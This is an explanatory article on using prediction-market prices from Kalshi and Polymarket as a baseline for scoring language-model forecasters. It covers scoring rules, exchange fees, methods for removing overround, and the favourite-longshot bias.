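# Market-implied probabilities as a baseline for scoring language-model forecasters

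## What is a market-implied probability, and why score a forecaster against one?

A prediction market is an exchange on which people buy and sell claims about future events, such as who will win an election or whether inflation will pass a certain figure. The market-implied probability of an event is the chance inferred from the price of such a claim. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) traces the practice to a computer network at the University of Iowa, where prices in 1988 predicted the presidential candidates' vote shares better than opinion polls did. Researchers who test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use such prices as a baseline. They ask a model how likely an event is, wait for the outcome, and check whether the model's probability or the market's was closer.

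### Contracts and order books

On the US exchange Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, at any price from 1 to 99 cents. Each contract has a Yes side and a No side, and Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* explains that if Yes costs 70 cents, No costs 30. The two buyers together therefore put up the dollar that one of them will collect. Polymarket, the other exchange that matters most here, works the same way. When an offer of 60 cents for Yes meets an offer of 40 cents for No, the exchange converts the combined dollar into one Yes token and one No token.

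Traders, rather than either company, set the price by posting offers to buy or sell. The offers no one has accepted yet make up the order book. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. The mid-price is halfway between the bid and the ask. "The price" could mean the bid, the ask, the mid-price, or the price of the last trade.

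Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a Kalshi contract that would pay out if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, the bid for Yes was 28 cents, the ask was 32 cents, and the last trade had been at 28 cents. Kalshi's site displays the last trade as a percentage, so it showed 28%, although the mid-price was 30 cents. Polymarket displays the mid-price, but switches to the last trade when the spread exceeds 10 cents.

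A price of 60 cents can be read as a 60% probability because traders buy when they think the event is more likely than that and sell when they think it is less likely. A trader who puts the chance at 70%, for example, expects 70 cents from a contract that costs 60. If enough well-informed people trade this way, about 60% of contracts priced at 60 cents should pay out. Bürgi and colleagues checked this on more than 300,000 Kalshi prices. They found that the share of winning contracts fluctuates around the price in the middle of the range, but that very cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply.

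A price is still only a loose guide to what traders believe. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if risk-neutral traders stake all their wealth on the side they prefer, a price of *p* is compatible with an average belief anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². At 60 cents, that range is 36% to 84%. Other economists showed that the price can be read as the average belief, but only by assuming that traders bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth and that beliefs are spread symmetrically. Manski's result matters less for scoring, because a baseline needs 60-cent contracts to pay out about 60% of the time, whatever the average trader believes.

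### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.80² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same forecast of 0.80 scores ln 0.80 = −0.223 if the event happens and ln 0.20 = −1.609 if it does not. Higher is better, and the unit is the nat. The log score differs from the Brier score mostly at the extremes. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a site where volunteers post forecasts, calculates that a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 nats when right and loses 2.3 when wrong. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens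 gets a log score of negative infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proves this for the Brier score. If the event has probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it reaches its minimum of zero when *p* = *q*.

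Plausible-looking scores can fail this test. Suppose forecasters are scored by the probability they give to the correct answer, and are asked whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly says 1/6 has an expected score of 0.72, but could raise it to 0.80 by saying 5%. Specialists can make this mistake too. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √Brier score), and described it as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster does best by answering 0% or 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the post, conceded the error.

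Two further words describe what makes a Brier score good. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen: of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. (It has nothing to do with a contract's settlement, which traders also call resolution.) The meteorologist Allan Murphy tied the two together in 1973:

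Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty here is *o*(1 − *o*), where *o* is the share of events that happened. If half of 100 events happen, uncertainty is 0.25. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the score is 0.25. Another says 90% for fifty of the events and 10% for the rest, and the events in each group happen at those rates. Calibration error is again zero, but resolution is 0.16, so the score falls to 0.09. If the second forecaster rounds every forecast to 100% or 0%, resolution stays at 0.16 but calibration error rises to 0.01, so the score rises to 0.10.

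### Why a Brier score of 0.08 can be good or bad

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. On a set where only 5% of events happen, a person who answers 5% to every question without reading any of them scores 0.0475, so a model that scores 0.08 has done badly. On a set of fair coin flips, the best expected score is 0.25, so 0.08 would be astonishingly good.

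Researchers can correct for part of this by comparing against a constant forecast. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On the more recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while answering every question with the overall frequency of Yes scored about 0.216. The models therefore got some information from the wording, which improved their scores by 0.024 to 0.033. But a constant forecast is easy to beat, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that without market prices or expert forecasts for comparison, they cannot tell how much better anyone could have done.

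The market price is a harder baseline to beat, and its difficulty varies from question to question. This matters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, which takes half of its questions from prediction platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that about half of these market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and that the price alone scores about 0.077 across the pool. A model with a raw score of 0.08 on that pool would be a little worse than the price. In July 2024, a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered one round of the same benchmark. On the 57 market questions that have since settled, the panel scored 0.083 and the price scored 0.100, so the panel was well ahead of the price even though its raw score was slightly worse than the model's 0.08.

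This is also why ForecastBench stopped ranking forecasters by raw Brier scores. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains that raw scores work when everyone answers the same questions, but not when a model released this year answers different questions from a panel surveyed two years ago. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, now adjusts each score for question difficulty, and it measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market price. Its July 2026 claim, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, relies on comparing forecasters who answered different sets of questions.

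Comparing a model with the market price only partly corrects for the choice of questions. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. With web search, seven of the ten scored better than the price on questions where it was between 40 and 60 cents. All ten scored worse than the price where it was below 10 or above 90 cents. These are point estimates without confidence intervals, but the difference is large enough that a model probably still gains from a question set with many toss-ups, even when it is scored against the price.

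### The edge

The edge is a single number that compares the forecaster with the market baseline, and it is positive when the forecaster did better. The Brier edge is the baseline's score minus the forecaster's. The log edge is the forecaster's score minus the baseline's, because higher log scores are better. Suppose the market price is 0.60 and a model forecasts 0.70.

| | Brier, price | Brier, model | Brier edge | Log, price | Log, model | Log edge |
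|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.16 | 0.09 | +0.07 | −0.511 | −0.357 | +0.154 |
| Event does not happen | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.13 | −0.916 | −1.204 | −0.288 |

The model loses almost twice as much when wrong as it gains when right, so it gains on average only if such events happen clearly more often than the price implies. One question is too little evidence to tell whether the model forecasts better than the market, so researchers report the average over many.

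Some evaluations report a ratio instead of a difference. The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. For the superforecasters' 57 questions, the edge is 0.017 and the skill score is about 0.17. Metaculus's Peer score, which is similar to the log edge, compares a forecaster's log score with the average of everyone else's on the same question.

When all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market price's score from each forecaster's score doesn't change anyone's rank, because every score shifts by the same amount. Vaticinus Research (2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. The subtraction does make the scores easier to interpret, because a score of zero then means that a forecaster did as well as someone who just repeated the price.

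Another way to score a model is to let it bet and count its winnings. *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* (Li, 2025) describes simulated betting returns and notes that they can reverse a ranking by Brier score, because a model that is good at forecasting sports earns little on sports markets if the other bettors are good at it too. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting skill. They cite a trial in which six models traded real money for 57 days. On Kalshi every model lost between 16% and 30.8%, while on Polymarket the average loss was 1.1%. Forecasting skill is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large difference between exchanges.

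### From a price to a baseline

ForecastBench, Prophet Arena, TimeSeek and Foresight Arena all compare models with market prices, but each builds the baseline differently. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) call Prophet Arena's version the Market Baseline. It is an imaginary forecaster whose forecast is always the market price. Building such a forecaster requires several choices.

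- Which markets to admit. Lee and colleagues required at least $5,000 of trading in each. ForecastBench also takes questions from Metaculus, whose headline figure is a time-weighted median of users' forecasts and not a price at all.
- Which number to take from the order book. On the inflation contract, the last trade and the mid-price differ by two cents, which moves the baseline's Brier score by 0.012 if the event fails and by 0.028 if it happens. Over many questions much of this should cancel out.
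- How to clean it. Buying both sides of the inflation contract cost 32 + 72 = 104 cents, and the two prices cannot both be probabilities. Yang and colleagues rescale such pairs to sum to 1. One could go further and correct for the poor record of cheap contracts.
- When to read it. In TimeSeek, Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of +0.167 against the price just after a market opened and −0.829 just before it closed.
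- Which score to use, and whether to report a difference or a ratio.
- Whether the model sees the price. Yang and colleagues put it in the prompt, and Lee and colleagues withhold it. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard models may receive a shown price, typically ten days old by the time forecasts are due, while the baseline uses the price on the due date. Dominus compared the two on 3,175 questions and got Brier scores of 0.0843 for the older price and 0.0767 for the newer. A model that repeats the shown price word for word therefore ends up with an edge of about −0.008, nearly half the size of the superforecasters' lead, without having made a forecast of its own.

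## How are the spread, fees and overround removed from a price?

The extra 4 cents it cost to buy both sides of the inflation contract were the spread, which did not go to the exchange. Kalshi charged its fee in addition.

Three costs can make a price differ from the probability of an event. The spread goes to traders who post offers and wait for others to accept them. The fee goes to the exchange. The margin goes to a bookmaker, a firm that sets its own prices and takes the other side of every bet. Statisticians have developed several ways to remove a bookmaker's margin from prices that sum to more than 1. On an exchange, most of the excess over 1 may instead be spread, which a researcher who can see the bids can remove without a statistical model.

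### What the exchanges charge

Kalshi and Polymarket mainly charge takers, the traders who accept an offer already in the order book. The traders who post those offers are makers. Kalshi set out its standard taker fee in a schedule it filed with its US regulator in 2022:

fee = 0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*)

Here *C* is the number of contracts and *P* is the price in dollars. The trade publication InGame (2026) checked Kalshi's fees in September and found the same formula in use. Polymarket uses the same formula but replaces 0.07 with 0.05 for elections, sports, finance and technology; 0.01 for economics, culture, weather and the rest of politics; and zero for geopolitics.

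| Price | Kalshi, standard rate | Polymarket, 0.05 rate | Polymarket, 0.01 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $0.63 | $0.45 | $0.09 |
| 50 cents | $1.75 | $1.25 | $0.25 |
| 90 cents | $0.63 | $0.45 | $0.09 |

*Taker fee on 100 contracts.*

The fee in dollars is highest at 50 cents, but as a share of the money staked it is highest on cheap contracts. A Kalshi taker pays a fee of 6.3% of the price at 10 cents and only 0.7% at 90 cents. Rounding can make the percentage much higher on very small orders because, under the rules in Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, most accounts other than those of direct exchange members hold only whole cents. A person who buys a single contract for 1 cent therefore pays another cent in fees, although the formula alone gives less than a tenth of a cent.

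Makers pay lower fees than takers. Polymarket charges makers nothing and gives the more active ones a share of the takers' fees. Kalshi charges makers only in some markets, and InGame reports that their fee is a quarter of the taker's.

Past fees depend on both the date and the market. Kalshi halves the rate for contracts on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indices, and it can apply a separate multiplier to any series of contracts. The data company Allium has logged changes to series fees since October 2025 (*Series Fee Changes*). Polymarket changed its rates on November 20, 2026. Until then it charged 0.04 for all politics outside geopolitics and 0.05 for economics, and through most of 2025 its global exchange charged no fees. A benchmark that uses two years of Polymarket questions therefore mixes prices from several fee regimes.

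### The range of beliefs at which nobody trades

A researcher can't remove the fee by subtracting it from the price, because the fee discourages both buyers and sellers.

Suppose a trader thinks an event has probability *q* and plans to hold any contract until settlement. Write *a* for the ask, *b* for the bid and *f*(*P*) for the taker fee on one contract at price *P*. Buying Yes costs *a* + *f*(*a*), so it is worthwhile on average only if

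*q* > *a* + *f*(*a*)

The trader could instead bet against the event by selling Yes at the bid. That brings in *b* − *f*(*b*), so it is worthwhile only if

*q* < *b* − *f*(*b*)

Buying No at 1 − *b* is equivalent to selling Yes at *b*, because the fee is the same at both prices. A trader whose belief lies between the two limits has no reason to accept either offer. If everyone's belief lies there, nobody trades at the current prices.

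On the inflation contract, the no-trade range without a fee would run from the 28% bid to the 32% ask. At Polymarket's 0.01 rate it would run from 27.8% to 32.2%, and at Kalshi's standard rate from 26.6% to 33.5%. Kalshi's fee makes the range almost three-quarters wider, but the centre stays within a tenth of a percentage point of the 30% mid-price. The mid-price therefore needs no correction for the fee. The fee makes it a less precise guide to what traders believe, but doesn't clearly bias it up or down.

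The last trade is harder to correct, because a researcher who has only a list of prices cannot tell whether the taker bought or sold. If a taker bought at 32 cents, that person presumably put the chance above 33.5%, so the fee would have to be added. If a taker sold at 28 cents, the fee would have to be subtracted.

Traders in the same order book can also pay different fees. The stockbroker Robinhood passes its customers' orders to Kalshi and, according to InGame, charges a flat 2 cents per contract. A Robinhood customer who buys at 5 cents breaks even if the event has a 7% chance of happening, while a taker who deals with Kalshi directly breaks even at 5.3%. A maker can do better still. Someone who thinks high inflation has a 31% chance has no reason to pay 32 cents, but can post a bid of 29 cents and wait. The bid narrows the spread while it is open, and if another trader accepts it, a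 trade takes place inside the range.

On some exchanges, subtracting a fixed amount is right. ForecastEx, owned by the broker Interactive Brokers, includes its fee in the price. The two sides of a trade together pay $1.01 for a contract worth $1 and split the extra cent, so subtracting half a cent from each price removes the fee exactly.

### Why an event's outcomes can sum to more than 1

Bookmakers quote odds instead of prices. Decimal odds of 2.5 mean that a £1 bet returns £2.50 if it wins, which is equivalent to paying 40p for a contract that pays £1 if it wins. The price is 1 divided by the odds. For a football match, the prices of a home win, a draw and an away win sum to more than 1. Bookmakers include this excess, called the overround, to make money. Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores*, put bookmakers' usual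 take at 5–10%.

Traders on an exchange keep the sum of the prices within limits, though nobody sets it. If the asks for a full set of outcomes summed to 97 cents, anyone could buy the set and collect a dollar. If the bids summed to more than a dollar, anyone could sell the set at a profit. Fees aside, the bids should therefore sum to at most a dollar and the asks to at least a dollar. The asks normally sum to more than a dollar, and the excess grows with the number of outcomes. With ten candidates and a spread of 2 cents on each, the asks sum to 10 cents more than the mid-prices do.

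Last-trade prices can also sum to more than 1 because the trades happened at different times. Suppose one candidate's contract trades at 62 cents after a good debate, while a rival's last trade, from before the debate, was at 40 cents. Those two prices sum to 1.02 even without a third candidate, but no trader could have bought both contracts at those prices at the same moment.

Even up-to-date prices can be inconsistent with each other, because each outcome usually has its own order book. Polymarket groups separately traded markets into what it calls an event. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, counted 614,883 markets with at least one trade, in 255,427 events. Sports events had five markets on average, and one had 144. Only traders who notice a mismatch and find it worth correcting keep the prices consistent.

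Traders often have little reason to correct small mismatches. Suppose the bids for three outcomes sum to 1.02. A trader can buy No on all three for $1.98, and two of the three will pay $1 each, for a certain profit of 2 cents before fees. But at prices like those in the example below, Kalshi's standard fees would come to nearly 4 cents, and the money would be tied up until settlement. On some Polymarket events, traders can use the same collateral for several mutually exclusive outcomes, which reduces the cash they need but not the fees.

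### When dividing by the sum is wrong

The usual remedy for prices that sum to more than 1 is to divide each by the total. This makes sense only if exactly one of the outcomes must happen.

Outcomes that overlap fail this condition. Suppose contracts on inflation of more than 0.2%, more than 0.3% and more than 0.4% trade at 75, 30 and 8 cents. These prices can correctly sum to 1.13 because inflation of 0.5%, for example, would make all three contracts pay. Dividing by 1.13 would wrongly cut the first probability from 75% to 66%. However, a contract with a higher threshold must never cost more than one with a lower threshold. The difference between neighbouring prices gives the probability that inflation falls between their thresholds, so the first two prices imply a 45% chance that inflation is above 0.2% but not above 0.3%.

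Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that some Polymarket events group questions of this kind, in which several answers can be correct, so we can't assume that an event's prices should sum to 1. Sometimes the number of correct answers is fixed at a number other than 1. For example, four teams reach the semi-finals of a tournament, so the teams' probabilities of reaching them should sum to 4. The formulas in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) allow for this by scaling to the number of outcomes that will succeed.

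A list of contracts can also be incomplete. If three named candidates trade at 50, 20 and 10 cents, the missing 20 cents may be the chance that somebody else wins. Dividing by the total of 0.80 would raise the leader's probability from 50% to 62.5%. Incomplete lists are easy to miss when the researcher adds up asks, because the spreads can bring the total close to 1. The safest check is to read the settlement rules for any result in which no contract pays or more than one does.

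### Four ways to remove an overround

In an election with three candidates, one of whom must win, the ask prices might be 0.62, 0.30 and 0.15, which sum to 1.07. Assume for now that these are the only prices available, as they would be if they came from a bookmaker. In the formulas below, *o* is the price of an outcome, *S* is the sum of the prices, *n* is the number of outcomes and *p* is the resulting probability.

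| Method | Formula | Favourite | Second | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw price | *o* | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Proportional | *p* = *o* / *S* | 0.579 | 0.280 | 0.140 |
| Additive | *p* = *o* − (*S* − 1) / *n* | 0.597 | 0.277 | 0.127 |
| Power | *p* = *o*^*k* | 0.597 | 0.273 | 0.129 |
| Shin | *p* = [√(*z*² + 4(1 − *z*)*o*²/*S*) − *z*] / [2(1 − *z*)] | 0.592 | 0.277 | 0.130 |

The common method, called proportional, divides each price by the sum of the prices. It is correct if bettors lose the same share of their stake on average whichever outcome they back. Here that share is 1 − 1/1.07, or 6.5%. Goto and colleagues object that this assumption conflicts with the favourite–longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes lose more.

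The additive method assumes that the bookmaker added the same amount to every price, here 7 cents divided by 3, or 2.33 cents. This is a larger share of the outsider's price than of the favourite's, so a bettor would lose 3.8% on average by backing the favourite and 15.6% by backing the outsider. The method can produce a negative probability when an outcome's price is very low. For example, prices of 0.85, 0.20 and 0.02 also sum to 1.07, and subtracting 2.33 cents from the last one gives a number below zero.

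The power method avoids negative numbers by raising every price to the same exponent *k*. A computer tries larger and larger exponents until the results sum to 1, which in this example happens at about 1.078. An exponent above 1 reduces small prices by a larger percentage, so the outsider loses about 14% of its price and the favourite less than 4%. The method is right if each true probability equals the price raised to *k*, with no extra multiplier. Goto and colleagues tested this by fitting a version that allows a multiplier. The multiplier would be 1 if the method were right, but it averaged less than 1 for every bookmaker they examined.

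Shin's method is based on the economist Hyun Song Shin's theory of why bookmakers have a margin, which Egidi and colleagues summarise. In his model, most bettors are uninformed, but a fraction *z* of the money comes from insiders who already know the result and bet only on the winner. The bookmaker cannot tell the two groups apart and sets prices to maximise expected profit. If the winner is the outsider at 0.15, each dollar insiders stake costs the bookmaker $5.67, compared with 61 cents if it is the favourite at 0.62. To protect itself, the bookmaker raises the outsider's price by a larger proportion. To reverse this, one finds the value of *z* that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example it is about 0.036, as if insiders had placed 3.6% of the money.

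That figure is hard to take literally. Goto and colleagues prove that the prices in this formula sum to exactly 1 when there are no insiders, so the formula attributes the whole margin to insiders and leaves nothing for the bookmaker's ordinary costs and profit. They also reason that, if the theory were true, bookmakers with smaller margins should have less accurate odds, because fewer insiders would be correcting them. They found no significant correlation between margin and accuracy, which is weak evidence against the theory. The formula could predict well even if the theory is false, because it may lower the probabilities of low-priced outcomes by roughly the right amount for some other reason.

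### What the bids add

Now suppose the three asks came from an exchange with bids of 0.58, 0.26 and 0.11. The mid-prices are 0.60, 0.28 and 0.13, which sum to 1.01. The half-spread of 2 cents on each contract accounts for 6 of the 7 cents of apparent overround. A slightly old quote in one of the order books could explain the remaining cent.

The choice of method makes little difference once the spread is removed. All four methods give the favourite a probability between 0.594 and 0.597 when applied to the mid-prices, and the outsider between 0.127 and 0.129. When applied to the asks, they give the favourite between 0.579 and 0.597. The proportional method's result changes most because the method treats the spread as a percentage of the price, when the spread is actually 4 cents on every contract. The additive method gives the same probabilities from the asks as from the mid-prices, but only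 because the three spreads are equal.

The same reasoning applies to the Yes and No sides of a single contract. The ask for Yes is *a*. The ask for No is 1 − *b*, because an offer to buy Yes at *b* is also an offer to sell No at 1 − *b*. The two asks exceed 1 by *a* − *b*, so the additive method takes half of that off Yes:

*a* − (*a* − *b*)/2 = (*a* + *b*)/2

This is the mid-price, which Shin's formula also gives when there are only two outcomes. The proportional method, which divides the Yes ask by the sum of the Yes and No asks, gives a different result. On the inflation contract it gives 32/104, or 30.8%, while the mid-price is 30%. The gap matters more for cheap contracts. With a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 3, the method gives 2.9%, while the mid-price is 2%. Prophet Arena's rescaling of Yes and No prices therefore gives cheap contracts probabilities somewhat above their mid-price whenever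 the spread is wide compared with the price.

Over many questions, the choice of method has very little effect on how a model scores against the market. If 0.597 is the true probability, using 0.579 worsens the baseline's Brier score by an average of only about 0.0003, the square of the difference. The superforecasters' edge on ForecastBench was more than fifty times as large. A careless choice of method is unlikely to create an edge of that size, although it could change the result of a comparison in which the model and the market are almost level.

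The mid-price means little when the order book is nearly empty. A bid of 2 cents and an ask of 98 cents give a mid-price of 50 cents, even if no trader believes the event has a 50% chance.

### Which method predicts best?

In tests on sports odds, methods that take proportionally more off unlikely outcomes tend to do better. Egidi and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison by Erik Štrumbelj, who scored the probabilities with the ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score for outcomes with a natural order such as win, draw and loss. Shin's method did best overall, beating both the proportional method and regressions fitted to past odds and results. Several earlier papers also found Shin's method better than the proportional one. In Egidi and colleagues' own plots of ten seasons of Spanish football, with odds from seven bookmakers, the proportional method tends to give draws a higher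 probability than Shin's does, while Shin's gives more to a home or away win as that win becomes more likely.

Goto and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test, using 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons and the odds of five bookmakers. They compared the proportional method, the power method and two versions of Shin's method with their own, which lowers every price by the same number of standard errors. Their method predicted best for most but not all of the bookmakers. They designed it in response to patterns in their own data, so the result would be more convincing if it held on other data too. They report that their code was credited in more than ten gold-medal entries in an annual basketball forecasting contest, but an entry's success depends on many things besides how it converts odds.

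If past results are available, a researcher can fit the correction to them instead of assuming one. Goto and colleagues also tried a model with a single fitted parameter, measuring how strongly a bookmaker's odds show the favourite–longshot bias. The model predicted better than two standard regression models for all five bookmakers. At one value of the parameter, it is identical to the proportional method, so a researcher can use the fitted value to judge whether any further correction is needed.

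Methods designed for bookmakers' prices may not work on an exchange. A bookmaker sets all the prices for a match together and builds in a margin. On an exchange, different people post the offers for each outcome, and there may be no margin left once the spread is removed. Shin's theory in particular is about a firm that sets prices, whereas traders set the prices on Kalshi and Polymarket.

The Polymarket data also give little reason to take more off unlikely outcomes by default. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated the returns from buying contracts below 10 cents and holding them to settlement. Buyers would have lost money on average when each market was weighted equally, but gained when each event was. In sports, they would have gained both per market and per dollar spent. The power and Shin methods would therefore have adjusted cheap sports contracts on Polymarket in the wrong direction,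 even though the methods owe their reputation to sports. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did not compare conversion methods, so their result does not show which would score best on exchange prices. But it makes dividing the mid-prices by their sum a reasonable default, and in the three-candidate example this differs from the other methods by at most 0.3 percentage points.

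## Are cleaned prices still biased, and should the baseline correct for it?

Prices can still be biased after a researcher removes the spread and rescales an event's outcomes to sum to 1. For example, contracts priced at 5 cents might pay out only 4% of the time. The power and Shin methods correct for an assumed bias, but measuring the actual bias requires a record of past prices and outcomes, not just current prices.

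### Why a price can differ from the true chance

Manski's range of 36% to 84% for the average belief behind a 60-cent contract follows if all traders have the same wealth and stake everything on the side they prefer. At price *p*, a dollar buys 1/*p* Yes contracts or 1/(1 − *p*) No contracts. Each Yes contract needs a matching No, so the Yes buyers must hold a share *p* of the money. At 60 cents, 60% of the money therefore belongs to people who put the chance above 60%. The average belief is 36% if they are barely above 60% and everyone else thinks the event impossible, and 84% if they are certain and everyone else is just below 60%.

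By the same logic, contracts on unlikely events can be too expensive. Suppose traders' estimates range evenly from 0 to 20%, with an average of 10%. One-sixth of the traders put the chance above 16.7%, so the price settles at 16.7 cents. If the true chance is 10%, the contract costs two-thirds too much, although traders are right on average. If estimates instead range evenly from 80% to 100%, the average is 90% but the contract trades at 83.3 cents. Disagreement alone can therefore produce a favourite–longshot bias.

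The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in 2006 with a model of more cautious traders, who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth *w* who believes the chance is *q* then buys

*w*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

A negative number of Yes contracts means buying No. Purchases of Yes and No must balance, which happens only when the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief. In the example, the price would be 10 cents. The result requires that rich traders' beliefs do not differ systematically from poor traders' beliefs. It does not require symmetric beliefs if traders have logarithmic utility, although symmetry helps with other attitudes to risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried a range of other attitudes to risk and found that the price was usually close to the average belief.

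But the average belief can be a poor probability. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* (2024) cites a proof that an average of well-calibrated forecasts is never well calibrated, and explains that averages are too cautious when forecasters hold different information. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two people each find an independent clue that takes them to 80%. Someone with both clues would say 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is 80%. Traders can learn from each other's bets by watching the price, so this problem should be smaller in a market than in a poll.

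A long wait for settlement also biases prices, because money held in a contract could be earning interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract settles in a year, everyone knows that the event has a 4% chance, and a bank pays 4% a year. A Yes buyer who wants to match the bank will pay at most 0.04/1.04 = 3.8 cents. A No buyer will pay at most 0.96/1.04 = 92.3 cents, which is equivalent to selling Yes for at least 7.7 cents. Any price between 3.8 and 7.7 cents can therefore persist, and the middle of that range is 5.8 cents, above the true 4%. For a 50% event, the range is centred on 50 cents. This effect raises the price of long-dated longshots and lowers the price of long-dated favourites. An exchange that pays interest on open positions removes most of the bias.

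Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in 2013 that calibration changes with both price and time to settlement (cited in Qiu and Qiu, 2026, *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*). Tied-up cash probably doesn't fully explain this. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared Polymarket events in which traders can share collateral between outcomes with events in which they cannot. Sharing makes it cheaper to bet against an overpriced longshot, so longshot buyers should lose less in events that allow it. They lost slightly more, 7.8% against 5.9% with each market weighted equally. Because the two groups contain different events, the comparison can't isolate the effect of collateral, but it doesn't support the tied-up-cash explanation.

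### A million questions

*The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues, PNAS, October 2026) compared 1,014,122 forecasts with outcomes. The forecasts span ten years and come from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money site Manifold. Events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, across twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years.

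According to NEWSru.co.il's *Israeli Scientists Tried to Answer the Question* (2026), the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They later became more accurate mainly because traders got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Using early prices therefore makes a benchmark's baseline less informative, but not necessarily more biased.

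The platforms did well on average, but they consistently overestimated the chances of events connected with military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those connected with elections. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled result. Michael Gilead, who led the research, also told the newspaper Globes, in *The researcher who tested a million bets*, that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. The overall result is therefore not much reassurance for a benchmark made up mostly of questions about wars and new technology.

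Economists disagree about how much the study proves. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, summed up the match between prices and frequencies with "Can't beat that". Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, called calibration "kind of a dumb standard", because a market can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution. But a correction can only fix calibration, not add information, so calibration is still the right thing to check before correcting a baseline.

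### How overpriced are longshots?

The favourite–longshot bias is one of the oldest findings about betting. In 1977, for example, Mukhtar Ali found it in more than 20,000 horse races. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and purchases at 90 cents or more as favourites, and treated every purchase as held to settlement.

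| Weighting | Longshot return (95% interval) | Favourite return | Longshot error, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each market equal | −6.30% (−8.38 to −4.22) | +0.28% | +0.24 (0.21 to 0.27) |
| All purchases pooled | −19.35% (−46.99 to +8.30) | +0.83% | −0.23 (−0.55 to +0.09) |
| Each event equal | +4.09% (1.29 to 6.90) | +0.39% | +0.20 (0.15 to 0.24) |

*The error is the share of contracts that paid out minus the average price. A negative number means that longshots were overpriced.*

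Longshots did worse in events with many markets, such as an election with a long list of candidates. Giving each event equal weight reduces the influence of those events and raises the average return by about 10 percentage points, turning the loss into a gain. Longshots also did worse in the events that attracted the most longshot money, so pooling all the dollars lowers the return by 23 points. Because those events held so much of the money, the pooled estimate is also very uncertain, and its interval includes zero.

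A benchmark that averages over questions is closest to weighting each market equally, or to weighting by event if it takes only one question from each event. The largest loss in the table, 19.35%, is therefore the least relevant to a typical benchmark.

Returns also exaggerate the problem. A Brier score depends on the error in percentage points, and the average longshot error is only about a quarter of a point whichever way one weights it. In two of the three cases, longshots won slightly more often than their prices implied. Buyers can still lose money on average when this happens. For example, suppose a 1-cent contract has a true chance of 0.5% and an 8-cent contract has a true chance of 9%. Buyers lose 50% on the first and gain 12.5% on the second, so the average return is −18.75%, although the average error is +0.25 points.

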